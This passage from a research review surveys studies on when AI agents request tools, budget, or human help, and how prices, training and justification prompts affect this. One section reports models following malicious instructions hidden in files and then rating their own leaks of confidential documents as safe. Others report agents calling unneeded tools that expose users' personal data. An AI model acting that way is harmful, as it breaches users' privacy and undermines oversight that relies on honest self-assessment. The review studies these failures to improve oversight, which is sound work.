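A balanced set can show whether a controller distinguishes good runs from bad ones, but not whether an operator would gain by using it. Suppose 90% of an operator's frozen runs would succeed. Approving everything would be right 90% of the time, while Opus 4.7 would be right 71% of the time if it approved the same shares of good and bad runs as in Ramp's test. The gain also depends on the price of an extension. If an extension costs only 2% of what a finished task is worth, the operator should approve any run with more than a 2% chance of success, and most of the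 controllers' refusals would be mistakes.

### Limiting tools before the agent starts

An operator can also use a statistical rule instead of a second model's judgement. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a rule that sets how many tools an agent can use, before the agent begins a task. A language model first ranks the tools by how likely the task is to need them, and the rule then sets the cutoff in that ranking.

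The payoff is 1 if the agent gets every tool it needs and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for each tool granted. Suppose the charge is 0.12 and a task needs the tools ranked first, second and fourth out of seven. Stopping after three tools gives a payoff of −0.36 because the fourth is missing, stopping after four gives 0.52, and granting all seven gives 0.16. The rule is trained on past tasks to compare stopping now with the best longer list, and the training gives more weight to mistakes that reduce the payoff more.

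On 67 customer-service tasks, using the model qwen-plus's ranking, the best fixed number of tools was five, which gave an average payoff of 0.300. The rule granted 4.34 tools on average and achieved 0.400, while a perfect choice would have achieved 0.513. In live runs, agents given an average of 4.4 of the seven tools succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% for agents given all seven. Chance could explain that difference, and the sample is too small to rule out some harm from having fewer tools.

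Feng and colleagues' agent succeeded 67% of the time when they gave it exactly the tools a task needed, and 24% of the time when they removed one of those tools. The rule therefore evidently withheld mostly unnecessary tools. But it did so by restricting access, so the agent never had to decide whether a tool was worth requesting.

### A price that worked until the agent had to write code

In *ALLOCBENCH*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested whether an agent itself responds to a price. The agent sees 60 items one at a time, each belonging to one of eight types, and can buy a limited number of types. Buying a type earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type. Three types are common and appear roughly 13 to 23 times each, and the other five only one to six times. The agent doesn't know which types are common, so it does better to wait until a type appears again before buying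 it. With three purchases, buying each type on its second appearance earns 43.0 points on these sequences, compared with 34.6 for buying on the first.

In the abstract version, the items are coloured balls, and the agent replies that it will keep one or pass. In the code version, the items are types of maths problem, and the agent buys a type by writing a program to solve it. The agent earns the points even if the program doesn't work, but it isn't told this. The price test used one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on 24 sequences.

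When limited to one purchase, the agent bought exactly once in every run, whatever the price. The points it collected therefore measure how well it chose.

| Price of a purchase | Points collected, balls | After the price | Points collected, code | After the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 24 | 13.5 | −10.5 | 9.9 | −14.1 |

In the ball version, the price improved the agent's choice of type. When purchases were free, the agent bought a type on first sight at 14% of its opportunities to do so, but at a price of 24 it did so at only 1%. It waited for better evidence and chose types that came up more often. The price deterred hasty purchases, but it didn't reduce the number of purchases, even at 24, when the most common type would bring in only about 19.5 points on average and the agent should almost always have bought nothing.

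In the code version, the agent did not respond usefully to the price. It collected about 10 points throughout and still bought on first sight in at least 85% of cases. With five purchases available at a price of 24, it lost 68.5 points in the code version and 61.8 in the ball version, while an agent that bought nothing would have lost none.

Wang and Xu also tested four models with a limit of three purchases and no price. In the ball version, the models made 4% to 28% of their purchases on first sight. When the models had to write code, the share was 85% to 99% for Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-mini, and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the programs also had to work, the share was at least 88% for all four. Theory predicts this general suppression for an agent that ignores its limit.

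The two GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on. Wang and Xu suspect, but have not tested, that training on unrelated coding problems teaches models to solve only the current problem, because a program written for one problem never helps with another. Their result means that an operator can't assume that an agent that responds to a price in a simple game will also respond to one during real work.

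### A price works better when the agent knows its chances

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a model that had more information to reason with. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to answer 1,000 factual questions and could search before answering. A correct answer was worth 1 without a search and a fraction γ with one, so a lower γ meant a larger penalty for searching. If the model has a 20% chance of being right without a search and 60% with one, it should search when 0.6γ is at least 0.2, that is, when γ is at least one-third.

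With its reasoning mode off, the model searched on 97.7% of questions, almost regardless of price. With reasoning on, it searched on 61.4%, but its decisions depended only weakly on the price. It tended to answer if it produced a plausible answer and to search otherwise.

Ding and colleagues then gave the model an estimate of its own chance of answering correctly. They produced the estimate by asking the model how confident it was and correcting the reply based on the model's past accuracy. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. With this estimate, the model searched much more when searches were cheap and less when they were expensive.

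Searches rose slightly, to 65.3% of questions, and the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. This small gain came from making the right searches rather than fewer of them. It fits Ramp's result that controllers applied their rule perfectly once they knew the chance of success. Wu and colleagues' models, which searched less as the price rose but still chose poorly, may have lacked that information.

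### How training can make an agent request more

When the prompt sets no price on tool calls, an agent's willingness to make them depends largely on what training rewarded. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Zeng, You and colleagues studied models that solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. The usual training reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. It includes no penalty for calls, so any call that makes a correct answer even slightly more likely raises the expected reward.

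As Qwen2.5-7B trained on this reward, its tool calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Calls rose even faster in a 3-billion-parameter model. In separate tests, Zeng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how often a model could solve a problem unaided and how many calls it made. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without the tool.

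They also report that giving models the tool lowered their accuracy on easy questions. Gemini 3's accuracy on the easy questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 98% to 86%. But they used the models' scores without the tool both to decide which questions were easy and as the baseline for comparison, so lucky runs without the tool may account for part of the fall.

### What a penalty per call changes

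To discourage unnecessary calls, Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, which was otherwise 1. A wrong answer earned −1 regardless of the number of calls. A correct answer earned 0.85 after three calls and still earned 0.2 after 16, the maximum.

Training compares 32 attempts at the same problem. If the model can solve the problem without the tool, attempts with no calls score highest, so training discourages calls. But training encourages them when the model succeeds only with three calls, because those attempts score 0.85 and the others score −1. The penalty is also low enough that a model with a 40% chance of being right unaided raises its expected score by making a first call if the call lifts that chance to just over 41%.

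| Model and test | Correct, no penalty | Calls, no penalty | Correct, with penalty | Calls, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 94.1% | 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% | 3.2 | 59.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% | 4.1 | 53.3% | 1.7 |

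Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty cut calls by 67% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one. Across the three tests, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by about 0.6 in the larger one, so the deterred calls would have added almost nothing to accuracy on average. Calls also fell by a larger share on the easy school problems than on AIME, a harder competition. The penalty seems to have deterred calls selectively, but confirming this would require checking that the remaining calls improved accuracy more than the deterred ones would have.

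The exception may be the smaller model on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by 4.2 points. That is just over one problem out of 30, so the drop could be due to chance. But a penalty that is harmless on average can still remove useful calls from some tasks.

### Teaching a model when it needs help

Training can also reduce calls without putting a price on them. Zeng and colleagues trained models on pairs of correct answers to the same question, favouring the answer with fewer calls. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter ReTool model went from 2.5 calls per question to 0.5, while its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. The model made fewer calls on problems it could usually solve unaided, as it should if the training is selective.

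In *SMART* (2025), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues trained five Llama and Mistral models, which are now old, on worked solutions that explain at each step why a tool is or isn't needed. On average, the trained models made 24% fewer tool calls than the untrained versions and performed 37% better. The results differed between maths problems and vague requests for which the model has to ask the user for missing details.

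| Model | Calls, maths | Correct, maths | Calls, vague requests | User's wishes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13% → 23% | 3.80 → 3.60 | 63% → 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51% → 55% | 3.77 → 3.80 | 70% → 78% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.82 | 46% → 50% | 1.80 → 3.34 | 59% → 82% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.79 | 76% → 70% | 2.52 → 3.89 | 78% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.94 | 68% → 73% | 2.71 → 3.51 | 62% → 86% |

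All five models made fewer calls in maths, but four of them made more calls when the user had left something out. If training had only made the models less likely to make calls, both numbers would have fallen. It seems to have also improved their selection of when to request help, and this is the clearest case of that here. Mistral-Small is a partial exception because its accuracy in maths fell by 6 points.

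The trained models still called tools unnecessarily. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 66% of GSM8K questions before training and 38% afterwards. On a harder set of maths problems, the rate stayed at about 35%. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help mark which steps needed a tool, so the training reflects GPT-4o's judgement as well as the trained models' limits.

### Whether learned restraint carries over

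Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for each action during training and showed it to the model, so that the model wouldn't learn a habit that suited only one penalty. Their agent, again Qwen3-8B, had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or write code based on a guess and run it. Each action reduced the reward by a stated factor.

Training raised the agent's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and cut the number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task. But the agent had learned one strategy for all prices, even though it could see them vary. It always ran a test before trying any code, even when the penalty for failed code was low. It changed its strategy with the price only when Ding and colleagues also gave it estimates of the likely file format, and its average reward then reached 0.268.

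Restraint can also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. After Wang and Xu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on their ball game, its purchases on first sight fell from 74% to 6%. It showed the same restraint when the balls became coins in a chest or arrows in a quiver. When the items became maths problems, it bought on first sight about as often as the untrained model, even though it only had to keep or pass, without writing any code.

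## Experiments that require the agent to give reasons

Requiring an agent to justify its requests takes only a few lines in its instructions, with no fee or training. Two studies tested such instructions and found opposite effects on the number of requests. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models told to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting made fewer calls, including fewer of the calls they needed. In *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), models made more calls when told to justify the ones they were planning.

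### Tasks with and without a need for tools

Sun and colleagues built a test called When2Tool from 18 simulated environments. Some require a calculation, some a fact, and some the result of following a procedure, such as running a short program. Each environment has three levels of difficulty. An easy calculation is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies two numbers in the billions or more. An easy fact is the capital of France, and a hard one concerns an invented event that appears only in the tool's database. Three of the environments need a chain of three tool calls. The main results come from 2,250 tasks in the other 15, split equally among the three levels.

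The six models, all open, were Qwen3 in four sizes (1.7 to 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Much stronger models have since come out. Without tools, the six solved an average of 69% of easy tasks, 54% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones. The tool can therefore still help on "easy" tasks, since the models failed about three in ten of them without it.

Sun and colleagues gave each model one of five instructions, which made tool use mandatory, did not mention it, allowed it only if necessary, called tools expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, or prohibited it. They ran each instruction in two versions, one in which the model acted immediately and one in which it first had to reason about whether it could solve the task directly.

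When the instruction gave no guidance on when to make calls, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. Adding the instruction to make calls "only if necessary" changed little. Qwen3-14B's calls fell only from 2,211 to 2,175, so the model apparently already classed nearly all of its calls as necessary.

### What a saved call costs

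To compare the instructions, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task and call the result the accuracy cost per saved call. On medium tasks, for example, the "sparingly" instruction led Qwen3-4B to make 0.86 fewer calls per task, and its accuracy fell by 20.7 percentage points. That is 20.7/0.86, or 24.1 points per saved call, which means the model lost about 24 correct answers for every 100 calls it saved.

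| Model and version of the "sparingly" instruction | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, acting straight away | 17.3 | 24.1 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 16.9 | 24.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, acting straight away | 14.9 | 24.3 | about 58 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 6.6 | 16.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, acting straight away | 2.2 | 1.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 5.8 | 15.8 | 25.1 |

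The figures are correct answers lost per 100 calls saved. The one marked "about" is calculated from the totals for Qwen3-14B. An operator can use the figures to find the break-even price of a call. Saving Qwen3-4B's calls is worthwhile only if a call costs more than 17% of the value of a correct answer on easy tasks, or 42% on hard tasks.

Sun and colleagues conclude that such prompts reduce calls indiscriminately, but the calls Qwen3-4B dropped under the "sparingly" instruction were less useful on average than those it kept. Without the instruction, the model made 2,118 calls and got 89.2% of the tasks right. It would have got about 52% right with no calls. Under the instruction, it made 484 calls and its accuracy fell by 18.5 points. The 1,634 dropped calls had therefore added about 25 correct answers per 100 calls, while the 484 it kept added nearly 90 per 100. These rates are approximate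 because the 52% also covers the tasks with three-call chains. Although the instruction mainly deterred less useful calls, it also deterred many that the model needed.

The harm also depended on the model. The same instruction cut Llama-3.3-70B's calls by 22%, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B made 23% fewer calls and gained 2.0 points. Both had been making well over one call per task, so they had more unnecessary calls to cut.

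### What reasoning first changed

Qwen3-14B shows most clearly what reasoning adds, because it made almost the same number of calls with and without reasoning under the "sparingly" instruction.

| Qwen3-14B | Calls | Correct | Saved per easy task | Saved per medium task | Saved per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to save | 2,211 | 93.7% | | | |
| "Sparingly", acting straight away | 1,020 | 77.3% | 0.59 | 0.53 | about 0.47 |
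| "Sparingly", reasoning first | 1,034 | 85.5% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

With reasoning, the model was better at choosing which calls to skip. It skipped more on easy tasks and fewer on hard ones, but it still skipped 0.28 calls per hard task, which lowered accuracy on those tasks by 9.7 points.

Better choices may explain only part of the 8.2-point gain, because reasoning also improves the answers a model gives without a tool. When Qwen3-1.7B was told to use no tools on the tasks with three-call chains, it got 27% right without reasoning first and 60% right when allowed to reason. It made few calls in either case.

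Reasoning did not help every model. For Qwen3-4B, it made almost no difference to the loss per saved call on easy and medium tasks. Qwen3-32B lost more per saved call with reasoning than without, but it also saved more than twice as many calls, and the additional calls a model cuts are usually more useful ones.

When the Llama models reasoned first, they almost entirely stopped calling tools. With no instruction about tools, Llama-3.1-8B went from 3,708 calls to 2, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama-3.3-70B went from 4,377 calls to none, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Both models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, so an operator who only counted requests could have mistaken this failure for restraint. Llama-3.3-70B made no calls even when told that tools were mandatory, and its accuracy was then 42%, compared with 55% when tools were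 forbidden.

### Information the models had but did not use

Sun and colleagues then asked whether the models lacked the information to choose well or failed to use it. They recorded each model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, after it had read the task but before it wrote anything. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Using 900 tasks, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the label from the hidden states.

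The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. On the 2,250 test tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in the six models, including the two Llama models that stopped calling tools when they reasoned.

The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, which suggests that it detects more than how difficult a task looks from cues such as big numbers in the prompt. Sun and colleagues also trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it got 82.2% correct, compared with 84.8% for the original. They accept that the original probe may still be using visible cues. On ordinary search questions, the original probe scored 0.67 to 0.80 without retraining, so part of what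 it learned was specific to the test.

Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model then wrote the rest. With this method, Qwen3-14B made 1,058 calls, about as many as under the "sparingly" instruction, and got 89.1% right, 3.6 points more than when it reasoned first.

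They also replaced the probe with the model's own answer to whether it could manage without tools. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 90.4% right when the probe decided and 87.1% right when the model's answer did. A model's answer about its needs is therefore informative, but less so than what a probe can read from the model beforehand.

### Agents that look up too much

When2Tool treats an unnecessary call as a waste of money, while Zhang and colleagues were concerned with privacy. Their test, OverAct, covers eight areas of personal data, including banking, health records and smart homes, with six tools in each. It has 720 requests from imaginary users, divided equally among precise, moderately specific and vague ones. For each request, annotators identified the smallest set of tools that the user's literal words require. In one example, a user asks for an update on their finances.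 The annotators allowed only the current account balance, but the agent also fetched transactions, savings, cards and account details.

Zhang and colleagues explain this behaviour with a cost model. Suppose an agent thinks a tool is needed with probability p. If it leaves out a needed tool, it bears a cost m, and if it calls an unneeded one, it bears a cost u. Calling is better when the expected cost of leaving the tool out is higher than the expected cost of calling it:

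p × m > (1 − p) × u, which means p > u/(m + u).

If missing a needed tool is four times as bad as making an unneeded call, the agent calls every tool that has more than a 20% chance of being needed. A vague request makes many tools seem fairly likely to be needed, and the agent calls them all. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. A fee on every call, needed or not, would also raise the threshold, to (u + fee)/(m + u), where m is how bad it is to miss a needed tool and u is how bad an unneeded call is. With m = 4, u = 1 and a fee of 1, the threshold would be 40%.

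Zhang and colleagues present the model as a way to organise their results, not as an account of what happens inside an agent. Under the model, a justification that nobody reads is an uncertain kind of friction because it changes neither m nor u. It can affect the agent's calls only through p, and thinking of a reason for a call may raise p.

The main measure is the scope ratio, the number of tools the agent called divided by the number it needed. A second measure, recall, is the share of needed tools it called. A third is the number of categories of personal data that the unneeded calls exposed. None of them measures whether the user got a good answer.

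The study ran from June to August 2026 on seven recent models from four Chinese developers: Qwen3.6-Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v3, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. Their average scope ratios ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. They called almost exactly what they needed on precise requests, and about 2.7 times as much on vague ones. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio but missed a fifth of the needed tools.

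### Reasons without a rule for removing calls

Zhang and colleagues also designed a remedy called SelfAudit. Before acting, the model lists the tools it plans to call, explains why each is necessary, finds the words in the user's request that support each call, and removes any call it cannot support. To find out which part mattered, they tested justification and removal separately and together. They used the moderate and vague requests and four models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code).

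| Condition | Scope ratio | Recall of needed tools | Unneeded calls per needed tool | Categories of data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.34 | 2.26 |
| Justify only | 2.42 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 2.46 |
| Filter only | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| Justify and filter | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.29 |

The fourth column is the scope ratio minus recall, which leaves only the unneeded calls. Justification alone made the agents request more unneeded calls and slightly more needed ones. Filtering alone removed 0.51 unneeded calls and 0.03 needed ones, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Adding justification to the filter removed another 0.04 unneeded calls and 0.02 needed ones, or about 2 to 1. Rounding makes the second ratio very rough, but the written reasons clearly contributed little. The full procedure cut the scope ratio by 26%, compared with 24% for a single sentence telling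 the agent to call only what the user's exact words strictly require.

The effect again varied with the model. Across all requests, SelfAudit cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's scope ratio by 41% and Qwen3.6-Flash's by only 5%. It raised DeepSeek-v3's scope ratio by 24%, along with its recall. DeepSeek-v3 had been failing to call tools it needed, and having to plan its calls led it to make more of them.

### Whether the extra calls were really worthless

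The test is based on the literal wording of requests, so it may label helpful calls as excess. Zhang and colleagues asked people to imagine making the requests and to judge 340 of the calls labeled excess. Participants wanted 11.8% of the calls, did not want 71.2% and were neutral about the rest. They wanted 15.6% of the calls when the request was vague and none when it was precise.

These ratings make the filter look less precise. If it removed wanted and unwanted calls in the same proportions as in the ratings, the 0.51 extra calls it removed included about 0.06 that users would have liked and 0.36 that they would not. Counting the 0.03 needed calls it also removed, the filter removed about four unwanted calls for every useful one, rather than 17 extra calls for every needed one. That may be worthwhile for medical records but not for a travel assistant.

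A list of permitted tools worked better than any instruction, but only if the list was exact. Given a list of just the needed tools, the seven models had an average scope ratio of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95. When Zhang and colleagues added unneeded tools to the list, excess calls rose roughly in proportion. An operator who grants a generous list should therefore expect the agent to use the extra tools.

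### Do reasons act as a licence?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models treat a reason for a call as permission to make it. One of their transcripts shows how this could happen even with the filter in place. A user asks for the latest on their social media, and Kimi-K2.7-Code plans five calls. It keeps the call for account settings because "my social media" includes them, and the call for private messages because "latest" could cover them. It removes only the analytics call. A vague request can justify almost any call, so requiring a reason for each one excludes very few.

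A separate analysis of the models' reasoning fits this explanation. In about a third of 480 transcripts, the models listed related information that the user might also want. The average scope ratio was 3.99 in those transcripts and 1.07 in the others. This correlation may not be causal, since a vague request could lead to both the list and the extra calls.

In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues had models list their planned tools with generic explanations, unconnected to the user's words, and then make all the calls. The scope ratio hardly changed (2.77 without the list and 2.69 with it), so listing tools and explaining them is probably not enough to increase requests. The increase may come from searching the user's words for support. Zhang and colleagues cite the control as evidence that SelfAudit works by tying reasons to the user's words, but it cannot show that because it had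 no removal step. Without that step, justification tied to the user's words did not reduce calls either.

The licence effect is also small and does not appear in every model. With justification alone, the number of exposed data categories rose 22% in Qwen3.7-Max, 19% in Qwen3.6-Plus and 8% in Kimi-K2.7-Code, but fell 2% in DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

The wording of the requirement may explain why reasoning reduced calls in one study and increased them in the other. Sun and colleagues asked the model whether it needed a tool, and "no" was an acceptable answer. When Qwen3-14B reasoned first, it made 28% fewer calls and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy, even with no instruction to save calls. Zhang and colleagues asked the model why each planned call was necessary, which assumes that it was. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so only a direct comparison of the two wordings could confirm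 this explanation. It would be useful to operators, because the justification fields in their software are usually worded as "why" questions.

### Do stated reasons drive the choice at all?

The agent may also make its choice by other means, with the stated reasons playing no part. Ramp's coding agents gave coherent reasons for extending their budgets, but their choices depended more on the wording of the prompt. The probe also suggests this, since the Llama models' hidden states distinguished the tasks that needed tools, but their written reasoning led to no tool calls.

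Research on confidence tests this more directly, because the right decision can be calculated from a stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, confident. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

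Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. That is still worse than the 0 it would have earned by never answering, because the models were badly overconfident. The experiment shows that the models' decisions did not follow their stated confidence, but an agent that had followed it would still have made many poor decisions.

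Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They measured the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and later asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted when a model would abstain, whether it was computed from the model's output probabilities or stated in words. They also altered the activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, which made the model abstain less often when they raised confidence and more often when they lowered it.

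These results may be compatible. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions had no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, and in a later version they named the confidence level below which to abstain. A model given only a penalty has to work out that level itself. It may therefore use its confidence to decide which questions to skip but fail to adjust how many it skips when the penalty changes. Having to give reasons could then improve an agent's choice of requests without making it respond properly to the penalty for making them.

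A model's stated confidence may also be a better guide to what the model will do than to whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* argues this from experiments in which a model sees its own earlier answer and chooses whether to keep it. If so, a reviewer could learn from a confident justification mainly that the agent intends to go ahead.

But text in a model's output can also direct its choices. The sentences that Sun and colleagues placed at the start of the Qwen models' replies changed whether those models called a tool, although Llama-3.3-70B mostly ignored them. In SelfAudit's filter, the model writes which calls to remove and then leaves them out. In both cases the text states a decision, whereas text that only gives reasons leaves the decision open, so the agent can continue with what it had already planned.

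### When the requirement breaks the request

A simpler explanation for the Llama results is that writing prose first made the models fail to produce the structured block that a tool call requires. When Sun and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B's reply to begin in the right format, the model called tools again and reached 79.9% accuracy. The models in OverAct did not have this problem, since their recall rose slightly when they had to give reasons.

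In this failure, the agent tries to make a request but none reaches the software, so it is neither deterrence nor refusal. Operators can detect it by looking for replies that announce a tool call but contain none. They should check for it before attributing any fall in requests to a justification requirement, especially with small or old models.

### Agents are lenient judges of their own plans

SelfAudit relies on the model to reject its own plans. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models are too generous when judging their own work. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, rate code or risky actions in a fresh conversation, in the same reply that produced the work, or in the next turn of the same conversation.

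In the code test, ratings from a fresh conversation distinguished correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. The models mainly overrated incorrect code. In one experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and 0 after leaking them itself.

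The bias arose when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a fresh conversation. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

SelfAudit has the model plan, justify and filter in a single reply, the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. Sending the planned calls to a fresh copy of the same model might therefore remove more unneeded ones. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and a list of planned calls may not produce the same bias as finished code. The fresh copy would also have to see enough of the task to recognise the needed calls.

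### Reasons for a reviewer who can refuse

Both main studies use short, self-contained tasks, not hours of work in which an agent could put off a request or get the resource another way. Neither has the agent give its reasons inside the tool call, which is how OpenAI's Codex does it. Zhang and colleagues tested recent models, but none from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

Nobody reads the reasons in these experiments, so they test only two of the four ways a justification could deter poor requests, effort and reflection. Effort appears to deter nothing, since models made more calls when they had to write reasons for them. Reflection helped some models when they also had an instruction to save calls or an open question to answer. The other two ways depend on a reviewer who learns something from the reasons and can refuse the request. The Indonesian application process was selective mainly because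 people expected such refusals.

An agent that expects a reviewer to reject weak reasons might drop the requests it can't defend, or it might make the same requests and defend them better. The social media transcript suggests that a model can use a vague instruction to find a plausible justification for almost anything. The four-condition test proposed earlier for requests for extra computing could distinguish between these responses, especially if it also varied how often the reviewer refuses.

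## Experiments on when agents ask people for permission or help

When an agent stops to ask a person something, it uses that person's limited attention. The agent may need information, such as which of two files the user meant, or permission, such as to delete one of them. Four recent experiments study the agent's side of such requests. None used a real person's time, so the agents could respond only to what they read about the person or the rules.

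### What a busy user's missing questions were worth

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could already complete and deleted one or two details from the instructions. The agent could ask a user, played by a second language model, for the missing details. The study also ran every task without the option to ask, which shows the effect of asking.

Before the main test, the researchers let agents attempt each task several times without the missing detail, to see how much that detail mattered. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) on 100 tasks that use tools such as search and databases. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

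| Missing detail | Tasks | Solved without asking | Solved with the option to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 50 | 8% | 64% |
| Sometimes needed | 30 | 57% | 70% |
| Agents can work it out | 20 | 90% | 90% |

Friction would do almost no harm if it deterred only the questions in the last row, but each question it deterred in the first row could cause a task to fail.

Pu and colleagues then added one of three notes about the user to the agent's instructions. The first described a supervisor who was present in the session and waiting to answer, and told the agent not to guess. The second described a user who was doing other work but was available. The third described a busy executive, whom the agent should interrupt only if it would otherwise get a fact wrong. Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of the 100 tasks three times with each note. Progress, the average share of a task's checkpoints that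 the agent reached, was 39.3% when the agent could not ask.

| Note about the user | Questions | Progress | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% | 0.09 points |
| Available, doing other work | 241 | 63.1% | 0.10 points |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% | 0.13 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% | 0.13 points |

With an executive to ask instead of a supervisor, the agent asked 142 fewer questions and its progress fell by 8.9 points. Progress is averaged over 300 runs, so one point equals three complete tasks, and the drop equals about 27 tasks, or 0.19 of a task per missing question. The 124 questions the agent still asked the executive added 16.7 points, or 0.40 of a task each. The deterrence was selective, because the missing questions were worth less than half as much on average as the remaining ones.

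If a complete task is worth an hour of the user's time, and partial progress counts in proportion, each question the agent didn't ask was worth about 11 minutes. The executive's note would therefore help only users who lose more than that to each interruption. Most people could answer "Which attendance file should I use?" much faster, so for them the note would do more harm than good.

The agent asked 80 fewer questions with no note than with the supervisor's note, and those 80 were worth only about 5 minutes each. With the executive's note, it asked 62 fewer still. Those were worth about 19 minutes each, compared with 24 minutes for the questions that remained. The second reduction therefore came close to suppressing questions regardless of their value, much as a longer walk to the registration site did little to improve selection in Indonesia. These figures are rough, since a difference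 of two or three points over 300 runs could be chance.

The notes also changed the advice to the agent along with the value of the user's time. The supervisor's note prohibited guessing, and the executive's specified which questions to skip. Some of the selectivity may come from that advice. An experiment could isolate the effect of the user's time by keeping the advice the same and changing only how busy the user was.

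How often the agent asked questions depended partly on how much the missing detail mattered. With the supervisor, it asked 0.99 questions per run when the detail was essential, and the totals imply about 0.78 on the other tasks. With the executive, it asked 0.22 questions per run when it could work the detail out, and about 0.46 on the rest.

### Why one level of friction does not suit every model

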